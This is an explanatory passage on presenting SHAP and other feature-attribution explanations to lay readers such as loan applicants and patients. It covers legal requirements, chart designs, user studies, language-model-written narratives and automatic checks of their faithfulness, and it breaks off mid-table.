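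On this reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. But the amendments postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. An applicant refused before then has a stronger claim under the GDPR, at least if the decision was fully automated.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts how well existing explanation methods meet the GDPR's requirements. They showed the experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, some made with SHAP, and collected nine valid questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their opinions on compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied.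 Because the participants were few and deliberately selected, the study is better evidence of which objections lawyers raise than of how common they are.

The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation helped people exercise their rights. By that standard, a lender should show the applicant the data behind each contribution. She can easily see if the lender has the wrong income, even though she can't check whether +15 is the right number for it. Colorado will soon require part of this. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes.

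## Showing contributions in graphs

A lender can draw the contributions it has chosen to report instead of listing them. SHAP users mostly choose between a bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot. The sketches below show the contributions to the loan applicant's prediction, with one plus or minus sign for each percentage point.

### Three ways to draw the loan example

A *diverging bar chart* starts every bar from the same zero line:

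```
                  lowers risk | raises risk
Debt ratio                    |++++++++++++++++++++ +20
Income                        |+++++++++++++++ +15
Credit history  -10 ----------|
```

The side of the line a bar is on shows whether the contribution is positive or negative, and the bar's length shows its size. Most software also colors the two sides differently. Because all the bars start from the same line, readers can easily see that debt ratio contributed more than income. But the bars don't show that the risk rose from 20% to 45%, so the chart has to include those two numbers separately.

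A *waterfall plot* starts each bar where the previous one ended. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a page of the software's documentation, the reader begins with the base value at the bottom and works up to the prediction:

```
Prediction                                                   | 45%
Debt ratio                               ++++++++++++++++++++ +20
Income                    +++++++++++++++ +15
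Credit history            ---------- -10
Base value                          | 20%
```

The connected bars show completeness because they run from 20% to exactly 45%. The positions in between are only running totals, like those in the first section's table. A waterfall plot suits a break-down better because the order is part of that method and every intermediate position is an output of the value function.

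A *force plot* puts everything on one line. Positive contributions push from the left, negative ones push from the right, and they meet at the prediction:

```
    Income          Debt ratio      Credit history
++++++++++++++>+++++++++++++++++++><---------
|         |                        |         |
10%       20%                      45%       55%
          base value               prediction
```

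The left end, 10%, is the base value plus only the negative contributions, and the right end, 55%, is the base value plus only the positive ones. Completeness is harder to see here than in the waterfall plot, because the reader has to notice that 35 points of positive contributions minus 10 points of negative ones equals the 25-point distance from 20% to 45%. Also, the positive contributions are on the left, where a bar chart puts the negative ones.

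### Units, color, order and the remainder

A chart's axis may not use the units that readers expect. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular tree method, SHAP gives contributions in log-odds by default. If the lender used such a model, the waterfall plot would run from −1.39 to −0.20 instead of from 20% to 45%. An applicant could easily mistake these negative figures for good news. Relabeling the axis doesn't solve this, because contributions to the probability have to be calculated separately.

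SHAP draws positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue. For a risk of default, red marks what counted against the applicant, which fits the usual association of red with bad news. If the lender reported the probability of repayment instead, her good credit history would be red. The car insurance interface in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) uses colors based on what the effects mean to the customer, with green for those that lower the price and red for those that raise it. This seems better for people who have never seen such a chart, provided that a plus or minus sign also shows the direction, because many color-blind people can't tell red from green.

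Charts usually list the largest contributions first, whatever their sign. Bove and colleagues' interface also let customers start with the features they could change, such as the type of coverage, or follow the order of the application form. Sorting by size puts the features in a different order for each applicant, which makes their charts harder to compare.

By default, SHAP's waterfall plot has at most ten rows. In the documentation's example, the three smallest contributions share one bar. Splitting this bar into two, one for positive contributions and one for negative, would avoid the cancellation described in the previous section. The plot also prints each feature's value in gray beside its name, so an applicant can check that the lender has her correct income.

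### Colored words

If the input is text, software can color each word, with the color showing the sign of its contribution and a stronger shade showing a larger one. Unlike a sorted bar chart, this keeps each word in its sentence. For example, a model of product reviews could learn that "problems" counts toward a positive review, perhaps because satisfied buyers write "no problems". Without that context, a positive bar for "problems" would look like a mistake.

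Colored text has the disadvantage that people compare shades less accurately than lengths. In an earlier example, "nice" contributed +0.4 to a film review's score and "good" +0.3. A reader might see that "nice" is darker but could hardly tell that the ratio is four to three. Colored text also has no place for the base value or the total. If the software scales its shades to the largest contribution in each text, a review in which no word mattered much can look as vivid as one in which a single word decided the score.

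In languages written from right to left, readers may not even be able to tell which word a contribution belongs to. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, tested the word labels in SHAP and LIME charts for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. They drew 200 words in each language, had text-recognition software read them back, and counted the corrections needed per 100 characters. They did this with two versions of Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the labels:

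| Language | 3.10.8, default | 3.10.8, with workaround | 3.11.0, default | 3.11.0, with workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 82 | 1 | 1 | 84 |
| Persian | 84 | 1 | 1 | 82 |
| Hebrew | 84 | 13 | 15 | 84 |
| Urdu | 98 | 100 | 34 | 98 |

In the older version, letters appear in the wrong order, and Arabic-script letters are also not joined. Programmers commonly worked around this by reordering and joining the letters beforehand, but this fails for Urdu because the Urdu font lacks the replacement characters. Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, orders and joins the letters itself. Previously readable charts that use the workaround can become unreadable after the update, without an error message, because the new version reorders text that has already been reordered.

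Most of the remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu come from the recognition software, which also made many mistakes on correctly drawn words. Zia and Malik's own package, SHAP-RTL, draws the labels equally well with both versions, but it draws them as images, which screen readers can't read. The layout still runs from left to right, and no native speakers took part in the test. The contributions were correct throughout, so the fault is only in how they are presented.

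These error rates apply to chart labels, not to colored sentences on a web page, where the browser arranges the letters. But Zia and Malik also warn that a fragment of a word in Arabic script has no valid form of its own, which matters in both cases because many language models split words into fragments. For such models, it is better to add up the fragments' contributions and color the whole word.

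### How well people read the three charts

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments to test whether waterfall and force plots are worth their added complexity. They expected these plots to help people more than bar charts do, especially people with more experience.

The first experiment had 267 participants after attention checks. A tree-based model predicted Boston house prices from twelve features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant received one type of chart for one house and answered nine questions, then did the same with another type of chart for a second house. Two questions were about the importance of features, four were about signs, and three were about completeness, which the paper calls additivity. One completeness question asked for the combined effect of two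 features.

Collaris and colleagues analyzed the answers with a logistic regression. Converting its coefficients from log-odds gives these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

| Questions about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Sign | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Completeness | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The differences between the bar chart and the waterfall plot are small enough to be due to chance. This is surprising for completeness, because only the waterfall plot uses connected bars to show it. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading the extra information may cancel out its benefit. With the second chart, participants did slightly better on sign and completeness if it was a waterfall plot than if it was a bar chart.

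The force plot did worse on importance and completeness. Participants also took longer to answer the importance questions with it and found it less informative. It did clearly worse when it was the first chart people saw, but not when it was the second. Participants who saw it second had already used one of the other two charts, which may have taught them how to read it.

Accuracy varied less between charts than between questions. Even with the best chart, a typical participant had less than a 50% chance of answering a question about signs correctly, partly because one of those questions was very hard (discussed below). One completeness question was also unusually hard because it asked for the smallest set of features that would raise the price above a certain value. If Collaris and colleagues had also accepted larger sets, 52% of participants would have been right. Leaving out both questions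 didn't substantially change the comparison between charts.

### The redesigned charts

Some of SHAP's default choices seemed likely to cause mistakes, so Collaris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 279 new participants and two redesigned charts. The new waterfall plot ran from top to bottom, and the new force plot showed positive contributions on the right. Neither redesign brought a notable improvement.

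The force plot's disadvantage shrank in the second experiment, but the evidence for this is weak. The regression coefficients suggest that, on importance questions, the redesigned force plot did about as well as the original, and the gap narrowed because the second group of participants did worse with the bar chart, which hadn't changed. The paper's conclusion that the force plot was "consistently worse" is therefore too strong.

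Participants' familiarity with charts and knowledge of AI made little difference to which chart worked best for them. In the combined data, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

Cunha and Barbosa (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Representations of SHAP Values*, also concluded that SHAP's charts can confuse even trained users. The participants had a background in mathematics or statistics and at least intermediate knowledge of machine learning. They classified cases first without the charts and then with them. This task is harder than reading off a contribution, because participants had to work out the class from the chart.

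Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots and tentatively prefer bar charts to waterfall plots. This preference is reasonable because the bar chart is simpler and did about as well. But both experiments used the same house-price scenario, in which the model predicted an amount, not a class such as "will default". All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so loan applicants in general might find the charts harder to understand. The force plot was also the only horizontal chart of the three, so its poor results may be partly due to that layout and not only to the idea of opposing forces. If a bank's loan officers already read waterfall plots with ease, these results are no reason to replace them.

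### The question 91% of participants got wrong

In one question about signs, participants were asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", because a contribution compares the feature's current value with the reference and doesn't show the effect of a further change. But 91% of participants answered either that the price would rise or that it would fall.

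Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants used common sense. People who know that crime makes a neighborhood less attractive will expect a higher crime rate to lower the price. That may be true in the world, and even in the model, but the chart doesn't show it. The quiz may also have encouraged the mistake. Participants could find the answers to the other questions in the chart, so "You cannot tell" may have looked like an option for people who had given up. Even so, a lender should assume that most applicants will read a feature's contribution as a prediction of what changing that feature would do.

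A waterfall plot shows contributions for only one prediction, so it can't show how a feature's contribution changes with its value. In an example from SHAP's documentation, a model estimates whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and one person's capital gain of $2,174 makes a large negative contribution. The waterfall plot doesn't show whether a larger gain would make the contribution more negative or a smaller one would make it less so. The documentation therefore uses a scatter plot of many people's contributions, which shows that small gains lower the model's estimate more than no gain at all.

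Bar charts and force plots have the same limitation, so the effects of possible changes need a separate chart.

### Labels and framing

Readers of a bar chart have to remember what the model's output measures to tell whether a bar is favorable or unfavorable. Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, tested two ways of making this easier. *Positive framing* expresses every contribution in terms of the outcome the user wants, such as eligibility for a loan. *Semantic labels* state the direction of each contribution in words, as in "this feature leads to +5% eligibility".

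Participants judged how understandable different explanations of loan applications and music recommendations were. Positive framing made the explanations easier to understand, even when the prediction was unfavorable. Once the explanations had labels, the framing no longer mattered, although positive labels did better than negative ones.

These results come from people's own evaluations, and people can misread an explanation that seems clear to them. Still, a label is easy to add and spares readers a mental step. It is probably most useful when the model predicts something bad, such as loan default.

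### Added context and interaction

Bove and colleagues tested larger additions with 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance. The participants had to advise a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. In the basic version of the interface, each feature had a card with its value and its effect on the price. The other versions added one or both of the following:

- *Context*: a note on how the model estimates prices, an expert's comment on why each feature matters, and a card stating that the model doesn't use gender.
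- *Exploration*: different ways to sort the cards, and the prices the customer would have received with other values of a feature.

| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions only | 14.4 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.9 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.3 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.1 | 4.79 |

Context and exploration both made people more satisfied. Context also raised the number of correct answers by about one on average, but this just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Exploration had no measurable effect on understanding. Participants were most satisfied with the version that had both, even though they answered more questions correctly with context alone. A lender that only asked its customers which version they liked might therefore not choose the one they understand best.

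The result for exploration needs some caution because the questions didn't cover what would happen if a value changed, which is what the additional prices show. They covered which features the model uses, what effect each had on the price, and whether that effect would be the same for someone else. Exploration might therefore have helped with the question that 91% of participants got wrong in the other study. Bove and colleagues also point out that a 2019 experiment by Cheng and colleagues had the opposite result, in which interaction improved understanding but not satisfaction.

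The experiment had only about 20 people per version, so it can't show which part of the context helped. The card about gender is appealing for lending, because applicants may suspect that the model uses information it never receives. The expert's comments are riskier because they describe how a feature can affect prices in general, which may not match its contribution for one customer. The interface should clearly separate the comments from the contributions.

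### Showing uncertainty

The three charts, as Collaris and colleagues tested them, don't show uncertainty. A bar chart could show it with a thin line across the end of each bar to mark an interval. In an earlier example, sampling ten orders gave the applicant's years at her current address a contribution of −0.2, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The line for that interval would cross zero, so the reader could see that the sign is uncertain.

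Waterfall and force plots make it harder to show that a contribution's sign is uncertain. In a waterfall plot, each bar starts from a different position, so there is no common zero line for the interval to cross. A force plot has to put the feature on either the positive or the negative side, so it shows a definite sign even if the data don't support one.

The chart should also state whether the interval covers error from sampling orders, error from sampling reference cases, or uncertainty in the model itself. SHAP's documentation suggests measuring model uncertainty by retraining the model on resampled data. This helps a developer judge whether a pattern is reliable. It is less relevant to an applicant, because the lender assessed her with one particular model and she wants to know what that model did. Collaris and colleagues leave the display of uncertainty to future research, so their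 experiments don't show whether ordinary readers would understand such intervals.

### A chart for the loan applicant

For a single applicant with three features, these findings favor a bar chart with labels, expressed in terms of the outcome she wants:

```
Your estimated chance of repaying: 55%
Reference applicant: 80%

Debt ratio      lowers it by 20 points  --------------------|
Income          lowers it by 15 points       ---------------|
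Credit history  raises it by 10 points                      |++++++++++
```

The two percentages at the top give the base value and the prediction, which the bars don't show. A line underneath could read: "These figures compare you with the reference applicant. They do not show what would happen if your income or debts changed." The experiments didn't test whether such a note prevents the common mistake, so the lender should show it to a few people and ask what they think a higher income would do.

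## Putting contributions into words

The warning under the applicant's chart had to be a sentence, because bars can't show that they don't predict the effect of a change. A lender can also put the whole explanation into sentences. Turning the signed numbers into text takes six steps:

1. *Choose the features.* With three, the text can mention them all. Longer lists need a selection rule, as the section on summaries explained.
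2. *Put them in order*, for example by absolute size or with the unfavorable ones first.
3. *State each direction*, such as "raised" for +20 and "lowered" for −10.
4. *Express each size* as a number, as a word such as "slightly", or as both.
5. *Name the reference* and give the base value.
6. *Add context*, such as how the applicant's income compares with the reference income.

### Two versions of the loan explanation

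The simplest way to write the text is with a *template*, which is fixed wording with gaps for the numbers. For the loan applicant, the completed template could read:

> The model estimates your risk of default at 45%, compared with 20% for our reference applicant. On average, your debt ratio raised the estimate by 20 percentage points, your income raised it by 15, and your credit history lowered it by 10.

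A *narrative* connects the same facts:

> The model estimates your risk of default at 45%, compared with 20% for our reference applicant. The largest increase, 20 percentage points, comes from your debts, which take up a larger share of your income than theirs do. Your lower income adds another 15 points, and your better credit history lowers the estimate by 10.

Both versions are correct and contain the same five numbers, but the narrative also shows how her values differ from the reference values and which contribution was in her favor. With the template, she may wonder whether her income was too high or too low. (A real letter would also describe the reference applicant.)

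But the narrative also makes it easier to draw a false conclusion. "Your income is also lower, which accounts for another 15" sounds as if any raise would reduce her risk. Unless the lender knows that the model's risk estimate never rises with income, the narrative needs the same warning as the chart.

Few applicants will guess that "on average" refers to the average over all orders. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) thought SHAP too complex to put into text that would be both manageable and representative, so they wrote texts only for leave-one-out contributions, which they call Occlusion-1. Their view seems too pessimistic if the text only has to report how the method divided the 25 points, but no short sentence will explain where the 20 came from. Leave-one-out is easier to put into words: "With the reference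 applicant's debt ratio, your estimated risk would have been 20%."

### Three meanings of "positive"

"Positive" can mean that a feature raised the prediction or that its effect was good. The applicant's debt ratio made a positive contribution to her predicted risk, which was bad for her. In medicine the word has a third meaning, where a "positive" prediction means that the patient has or will get the disease.

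An example in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) shows how easily these meanings get mixed up. An applicant asks for €3,632 of credit, and positive SHAP values count toward bad credit. The amount has a value of +0.13, the applicant's age of 22 has −0.12, and three other features have small negative values. The amount is therefore the only one of the five features that counts against the applicant. But a plain description of this case gives the prediction as good credit risk and then lists the credit amount first, with its +0.13, so most readers would take it for the strongest point in the applicant's favor.

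The narrative version of the example gets the direction right, but it calls the contribution of +0.13 a "negative signal", and the caption describes the case as a high-risk prediction. Researchers who specialize in these texts can lose track of what "positive" and "negative" refer to, so a lender's staff will too.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi et al., 2026) reports a similar mistake by a language model that explained a stroke prediction to a patient. The language model listed all the main features as reasons for the positive prediction, although hypertension and gender had negative SHAP values and so had pushed the output toward a negative prediction.

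It is safest to avoid "positive" and "negative" in texts for the public. "Raised your estimated risk" can replace them when describing the output, and "counted in your favor" when describing what it means for the reader. The sentence should also give the feature's value. "Hypertension lowered your risk" would confuse a patient, but "not having hypertension lowered your risk" makes sense, if the data support it.

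### Words and numbers for size

Rago and colleagues' texts explain estimates from QCancer, an algorithm that predicts cancer risk. One fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker, has an estimated 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. The first line of her explanation is "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)". This line is a good template in most respects because it gives the feature, its value, the direction and size of the contribution, and the reference value.

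The percent sign is ambiguous, though. The figure is in percentage points, so her estimated risk without the symptom would be 1.1%, but a reader who takes the figure as a relative increase will get 24.4%. The six contributions in the explanation also add up to 108 points, more than three times her estimated risk, because leave-one-out counts interactions more than once. Writers who use leave-one-out should therefore warn readers not to add up the contributions.

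Words such as "strongly" are easier to read than numbers, but they need thresholds. Fixed thresholds give each word the same meaning for every applicant. If a lender instead defined the words relative to each applicant's largest contribution, debt ratio's +20 would be "strong", but so would a +2 for someone whose other contributions were even smaller. With fixed thresholds, "strongly" could mean at least 10 percentage points, "moderately" 3 to 10, and "slightly" less than 3. The text should still print the number, since contributions of 9.9 and 10.1 points would get different words.

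Thresholds for words like "moderate" should also use the scale that the reader sees. A contribution of +0.5 in log-odds raises one applicant's risk from 50% to 62%, but another's from 2% to only 3.3%. Calling both increases "moderate" would mislead one of them.

### "Because" and the order of a story

"The estimate is higher because of your debt ratio" is a causal claim about the model, which is fair if the attribution method changes the model's inputs directly. But "You are likely to default because of your debts" is a causal claim about the applicant's life, and contributions don't support it. Writers can avoid most such errors by describing what raised or lowered the estimate, rather than what will happen to the person.

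Cedro and Martens want explanations to contain more causal language. They argue that a description lists what influenced a prediction and leaves readers to work out why it occurred. They define a narrative as having a continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. They cite reading research showing that gaps in a text's cohesion slow readers and make them infer the missing links.

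A list of contributions contains few connections, even when there is good reason to write connected prose. Contributions share a total and can offset one another, but a writer who wants to tell more of a story has to invent it. In Cedro and Martens' example, the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, and the other features then act as counterweights one after another, although Shapley values have no such sequence.

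The example concludes that the favorable features outweigh the credit amount and that the model "therefore" predicts good credit. That prediction doesn't follow either. The five contributions sum to −0.09, which only places the output below the base value, and the narrative gives neither the base value nor the cutoff. If the base value were a 65% probability of bad credit, the output would be 56%, and a model with a 50% cutoff would still predict bad credit.

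Interaction values give the writer a connection between features that is actually in the model. For the loan applicant, the writer could include "On its own, your debt ratio would have raised the reference applicant's risk by 15 points, and your income would have raised it by 10. Together they would have raised it by 40." The writer can also follow the order of a break-down, provided the text mentions that someone chose that order.

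Cedro and Martens also propose seven automatic measures of how narrative a text is. One of them uses *perplexity*, which is lower the more easily a language model can predict the words of a text. It shuffles the sentences and calculates:

continuous structure rate = (perplexity when shuffled − original perplexity) / original perplexity

If shuffling raises the perplexity from 20 to 26, the rate is 0.3. A list of separate facts should score lower, because its sentences hardly depend on their order. In tests on six datasets, the seven measures separated narratives from descriptions more reliably than standard text metrics, on which tautological text could score as well or better. But the seven measures assess form, so a narrative in which our applicant's credit history raised her risk and her debts lowered it could score just as well as the correct one.

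### From templates to language models

Reason codes in refusal letters are very simple templates. Longer templates typically insert the features in order of importance, as in the first loan text. Cedro and Martens describe templates as controllable but rigid, and language models as more fluent but harder to control and prone to producing made-up content.

A language model needs at least the following in its prompt to write the loan narrative:

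- the prediction, the base value, and what the output measures
- each feature's name, its contribution, and its value for both the applicant and the reference applicant
- instructions about length, tone and forbidden claims

The language model can't reliably determine whether +20 is favorable without the meaning of the output, or whether her income is high or low without the reference values.

SHAPstories, an early system by Martens and colleagues, prompts a language model to write a story based on the SHAP values, without showing it any examples. Explingo, by Zytek and colleagues, includes example texts in the prompt and uses a language model to grade the results for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Examples are a practical way to set a house style, though a language model may copy their content along with their tone.

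Musicco and colleagues' system, XstrAI, divides the work among several calls to a language model:

1. A program stores the prediction, SHAP values, feature descriptions and restrictions in a fixed record.
2. The first call plans the explanation for a particular kind of reader, including the order, tone and necessary cautions.
3. The second call writes the text from the record and the plan.
4. The third call compares the text with the record and either accepts it or sends it back, at most twice.

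The third call detected the mistake in the stroke explanation and returned an instruction to separate the features pushing toward "positive" from those pushing away. The next section covers how reliable such checks are. Either way, separating the plan from the facts lets a developer see whether an error came from the planning or the writing.

### Marking what the model did not supply

NEURON (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) is a system for predicting whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The prompt for its language model combines the features that mattered most to the prediction with four other blocks of evidence: the patient's measurements, concepts from a medical terminology, general clinical knowledge and the patient's notes.

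In a sample output, the closing paragraph attributes the patient's low blood oxygen to likely pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and recommends monitoring the kidneys more closely. This may be sound medicine, but it can't come from the SHAP values, which contain no diagnoses or treatments. The prompt also forbids mentioning SHAP or attribution. The full output has a separate section for each kind of evidence, but the closing paragraph merges them, and a busy doctor may read only that paragraph.

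XstrAI takes the opposite approach and prohibits causal, diagnostic and treatment claims, which might make its texts less helpful to a doctor. Context is worth including if the text labels it as background. A lender could write, for example, "Background, not part of the model's calculation: lenders look at debt ratio because it shows how much of your income is already committed."

### Different texts for different readers

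XstrAI writes separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists from the same record. Patients get plain, non-alarming language, clinicians get more medical detail, and data scientists get the direction, rank and relative size of the contributions. For the loan applicant's credit history, the equivalent might be:

| Reader | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Your credit history counted in your favor and lowered your estimated risk by 10 percentage points on average. |
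| Loan officer | Credit history offsets 10 of the 35 points that debt ratio and income added. |
| Developer | Credit history: −10 percentage points, third by absolute size (Shapley value, single reference case). |

The vocabulary and detail of an explanation can vary, but it must preserve the sign and relative sizes of the contributions. To spare an applicant's feelings, a lender could easily replace "raised by 20 points" with "played a role", but the applicant would then know less than the loan officer about the main reason for her score.

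Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with 11 alternatives, including their own version of Explingo, on predictions of diabetes and stroke. XstrAI's texts were the favorites for patients and clinicians, but a single prompt that named the audience did better for data scientists, perhaps because they need less translation. Language models and a sample of people from each audience judged the texts, but their preferences don't show how well readers understood them.

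### Text compared with charts

Rago and colleagues' experiments are among the few that compare text and charts with the same contributions. They had 94 participants from the general public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts and one form of leave-one-out explanation, either a chart or a list of sentences, for one low-risk and one high-risk patient each. They rated how well they understood each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10:

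| Explanation | General public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Leave-one-out, chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Leave-one-out, text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

The last two rows differ only in format, so they give the fair comparison. The public rated the text about one point higher than the chart (p = 0.03), while the students rated them almost the same. The text and the SHAP chart differ in both format and attribution method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format. The charts also came with a few lines of introduction, so every group saw some text.

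These ratings are people's opinions of their own understanding. To test that understanding, Rago and colleagues asked participants to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four options, which gave a 25% chance of guessing correctly. For leave-one-out, a typical participant's chance of answering correctly, converted from odds, was 24% among the public and 39% among the students. For SHAP, it was 32% and 24%, respectively. Only the students' result for leave-one-out was reliably better than guessing, even though the correct answer had appeared on the previous page in nearly the same words.

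Rago and colleagues suspect that the question was too hard. Most participants could name the most important feature, so they had understood something. The analysis of the question about meaning combined charts and text, so it can't show whether sentences improve measured understanding.

Earlier studies that they summarize also suggest that preference and understanding should be considered separately. Szymanski and colleagues found that lay users preferred visual explanations but misread them more often than text. In Rago and colleagues' study, members of the public tended to prefer text and found it clearer, so preference may depend on the particular chart and wording.

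The scores for NEURON look like further support for text, with 0.807 for its narratives against 0.558 for SHAP explanations on "human-aligned" criteria. No humans gave these scores. A language model, gpt-oss:20b, rated 30 regenerated explanations of each kind, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave an evaluation by clinicians to future work. The overall score averages four ratings:

| Criterion | SHAP as text | Narrative |
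|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the last three criteria. The researchers had turned the SHAP values into text for this comparison, so the scores don't compare text with graphs. The narratives also drew on clinical knowledge and patient notes that the SHAP texts lacked, which could explain much of the difference.

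To check whether applicants understand its letters, a lender should ask a few of them factual questions, such as whether their credit history raised or lowered the estimate. Some questions should be about things the letter doesn't state. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people with both kinds of question and found that those who understood more were not necessarily better at judging which of their answers were right.

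### Answering questions

A letter can't answer every question an applicant might have, but a chat assistant could let her ask more. Rago and colleagues cite a study by Schmude and colleagues in which plain text led to worse comprehension than dialogue or interactive explanations, and people liked it less. Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025) worked with machine-learning modelers and a breadmaking expert to build a chat assistant into an application for the French breadmaking industry. In feedback sessions they noted some unique advantages of language models for this purpose, but also "a host of challenges". This feedback is qualitative and comes from people who helped design the tool, so it is weak evidence about loan applicants.

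An applicant will probably first ask what would happen if she paid off part of her debt. The table of contributions doesn't contain the answer, but a language model may well give one anyway, so the lender should let it run the credit model on the changed application.

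## Whether the text is faithful to the attributions

A language model can receive a correct table of contributions and still write a letter that contradicts it. To find such mistakes, a checker has to compare four kinds of claim with the table:

- *Sign*: whether each feature raised or lowered the output.
- *Rank*: which feature mattered most, second most and so on, by absolute size.
- *Feature value*: the applicant's own data, such as her income.
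- *Coverage*: whether the text mentions every feature it was supposed to explain.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, introduced accuracy scores of the first three kinds for narratives, adapting measures that researchers had used to compare attribution methods with one another. The score for signs is:

sign accuracy = features with the correct direction / features whose direction the text gives

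Coverage needs a separate score, because otherwise a text could reach 100% by mentioning only the easy features.

### Auditing a faulty loan letter

Suppose the lender's language model writes this to the loan applicant:

> The model estimates your risk of default at 45%, compared with 20% for our reference applicant. Your debt ratio raised the estimate the most, followed by your income. Your credit history raised it a little further.

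| Feature | Contribution | Direction in the letter | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +20 | Raised | Correct | Correct |
| Income | +15 | Raised | Correct | Correct |
| Credit history | −10 | Raised | Wrong | Correct |

Two of the letter's three signs are right, so sign accuracy is 67%. Rank accuracy and coverage are both 100%. The letter gives no feature values, so it has no score for them.

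The letter gets the sign wrong for the only feature in the applicant's favor. Its score of 67% still makes it look mostly right, though a writer could get the same score by calling every feature unfavorable without reading the table. A lender should therefore also calculate sign accuracy for favorable features alone, which here is 0%.

Printing the sizes would have helped, because an attentive reader could then have noticed that 20, 15 and 10 add up to 45 points, although the two risks are only 25 points apart.

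Rank accuracy is stricter than sign accuracy. If the letter had put income ahead of debt ratio, two features would have been in the wrong place and rank accuracy would have fallen to 33%.

### Reasons that the table can't confirm

A letter can also pass every check and still mislead:

> Your debt ratio raised the estimate by 20 points because people with heavy debts put off paying their bills. Your lower income added 15 because it leaves you nothing for emergencies. Your better credit history lowered it by 10 because it shows you are careful with money.

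All the signs, sizes and ranks are correct, but none of the three reasons comes from the table. The second is a claim about the applicant's life that the lender may have no data on.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such reasons assumptions, and count them under plausibility instead of faithfulness. They tried to detect bad ones with perplexity, which should be higher for unreasonable statements. This worked well on 47 assumptions that they rewrote by hand to be less reasonable, where perplexity fell for only five. But a language model asked to justify a false sign will tend to generate a reason that sounds sensible. When they gave four models false contributions to explain, the perplexity of the resulting assumptions didn't consistently rise, and for two of them it fell.

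Even a perfect test of plausibility wouldn't show whether the text is faithful, because a reason can be true of borrowers in general but unrelated to how this model works.

### Automatic checking

Nobody can check thousands of letters by hand, so researchers use a second language model, the extractor:

1. The extractor reads the text without seeing the contributions.
2. It lists each feature mentioned, with the rank, sign and value that the text gives.
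3. An ordinary program compares this list with the table and reports the differences.

Hiding the contributions matters because an extractor that knew the right answers might read them into the text.

To test their extractor, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the contributions among the features before a language model wrote the narratives, so that the texts would contradict the original tables. The extractor found at least one error in each of the 60 narratives. It also flagged 8 of another 60 that the researchers had written themselves from correct tables. Seven of these 8 turned out to contain mistakes or ambiguous wording, which leaves one false alarm among 53 correct texts.

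The first result is weaker than it looks. Shuffling usually puts several errors into a text, and the extractor had to find only one of them, whereas our faulty loan letter has a single wrong sign. Also, an extractor that found all 60 could still miss up to about 5% in the long run.

Van den Bulck and colleagues chose an extractor from a company whose models had not written any of their texts, in case models are biased toward their own family's writing. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. Only one of the six errors involved a sign.

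Ranks cause more trouble. If a text says one feature "slightly" improved a football team's chances and the next gave them "a minor boost", it isn't clear which mattered more. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had five language models vote on such cases. Voting removed some errors, but in three of five designs it did worse than the best extractor, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, alone, because weaker models could outvote it. Some of these false alarms are still useful, because if five models extract different rankings from a letter, an applicant may also be unable to tell which feature it presents as more important.

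### Returning errors to the writer

He and Martens also used the extractor to improve texts. Their system sends the errors it finds back to the language model that wrote the narrative, and the model revises the text up to twice. In the simplest version, the feedback gives only the feature and the type of error, such as a wrong sign. In another version, a program looks up the right answer and adds it to the feedback.

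The study started with 100 narratives from five datasets, all written by an older DeepSeek model and each covering four features. Although 96% of the signs, 90% of the ranks and 99% of the values were correct, 31 narratives contained at least one error. Each narrative makes up to twelve checkable claims (a sign, rank and value for each feature), so even a low error rate per claim leaves many narratives with an error.

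Five models then revised the same narratives. The accuracies below are for the version that includes the right answer, and show the original texts followed by the first and second revisions:

| Model | Sign accuracy (%) | Rank accuracy (%) | Faulty texts left, answer included | Faulty texts left, error type only |
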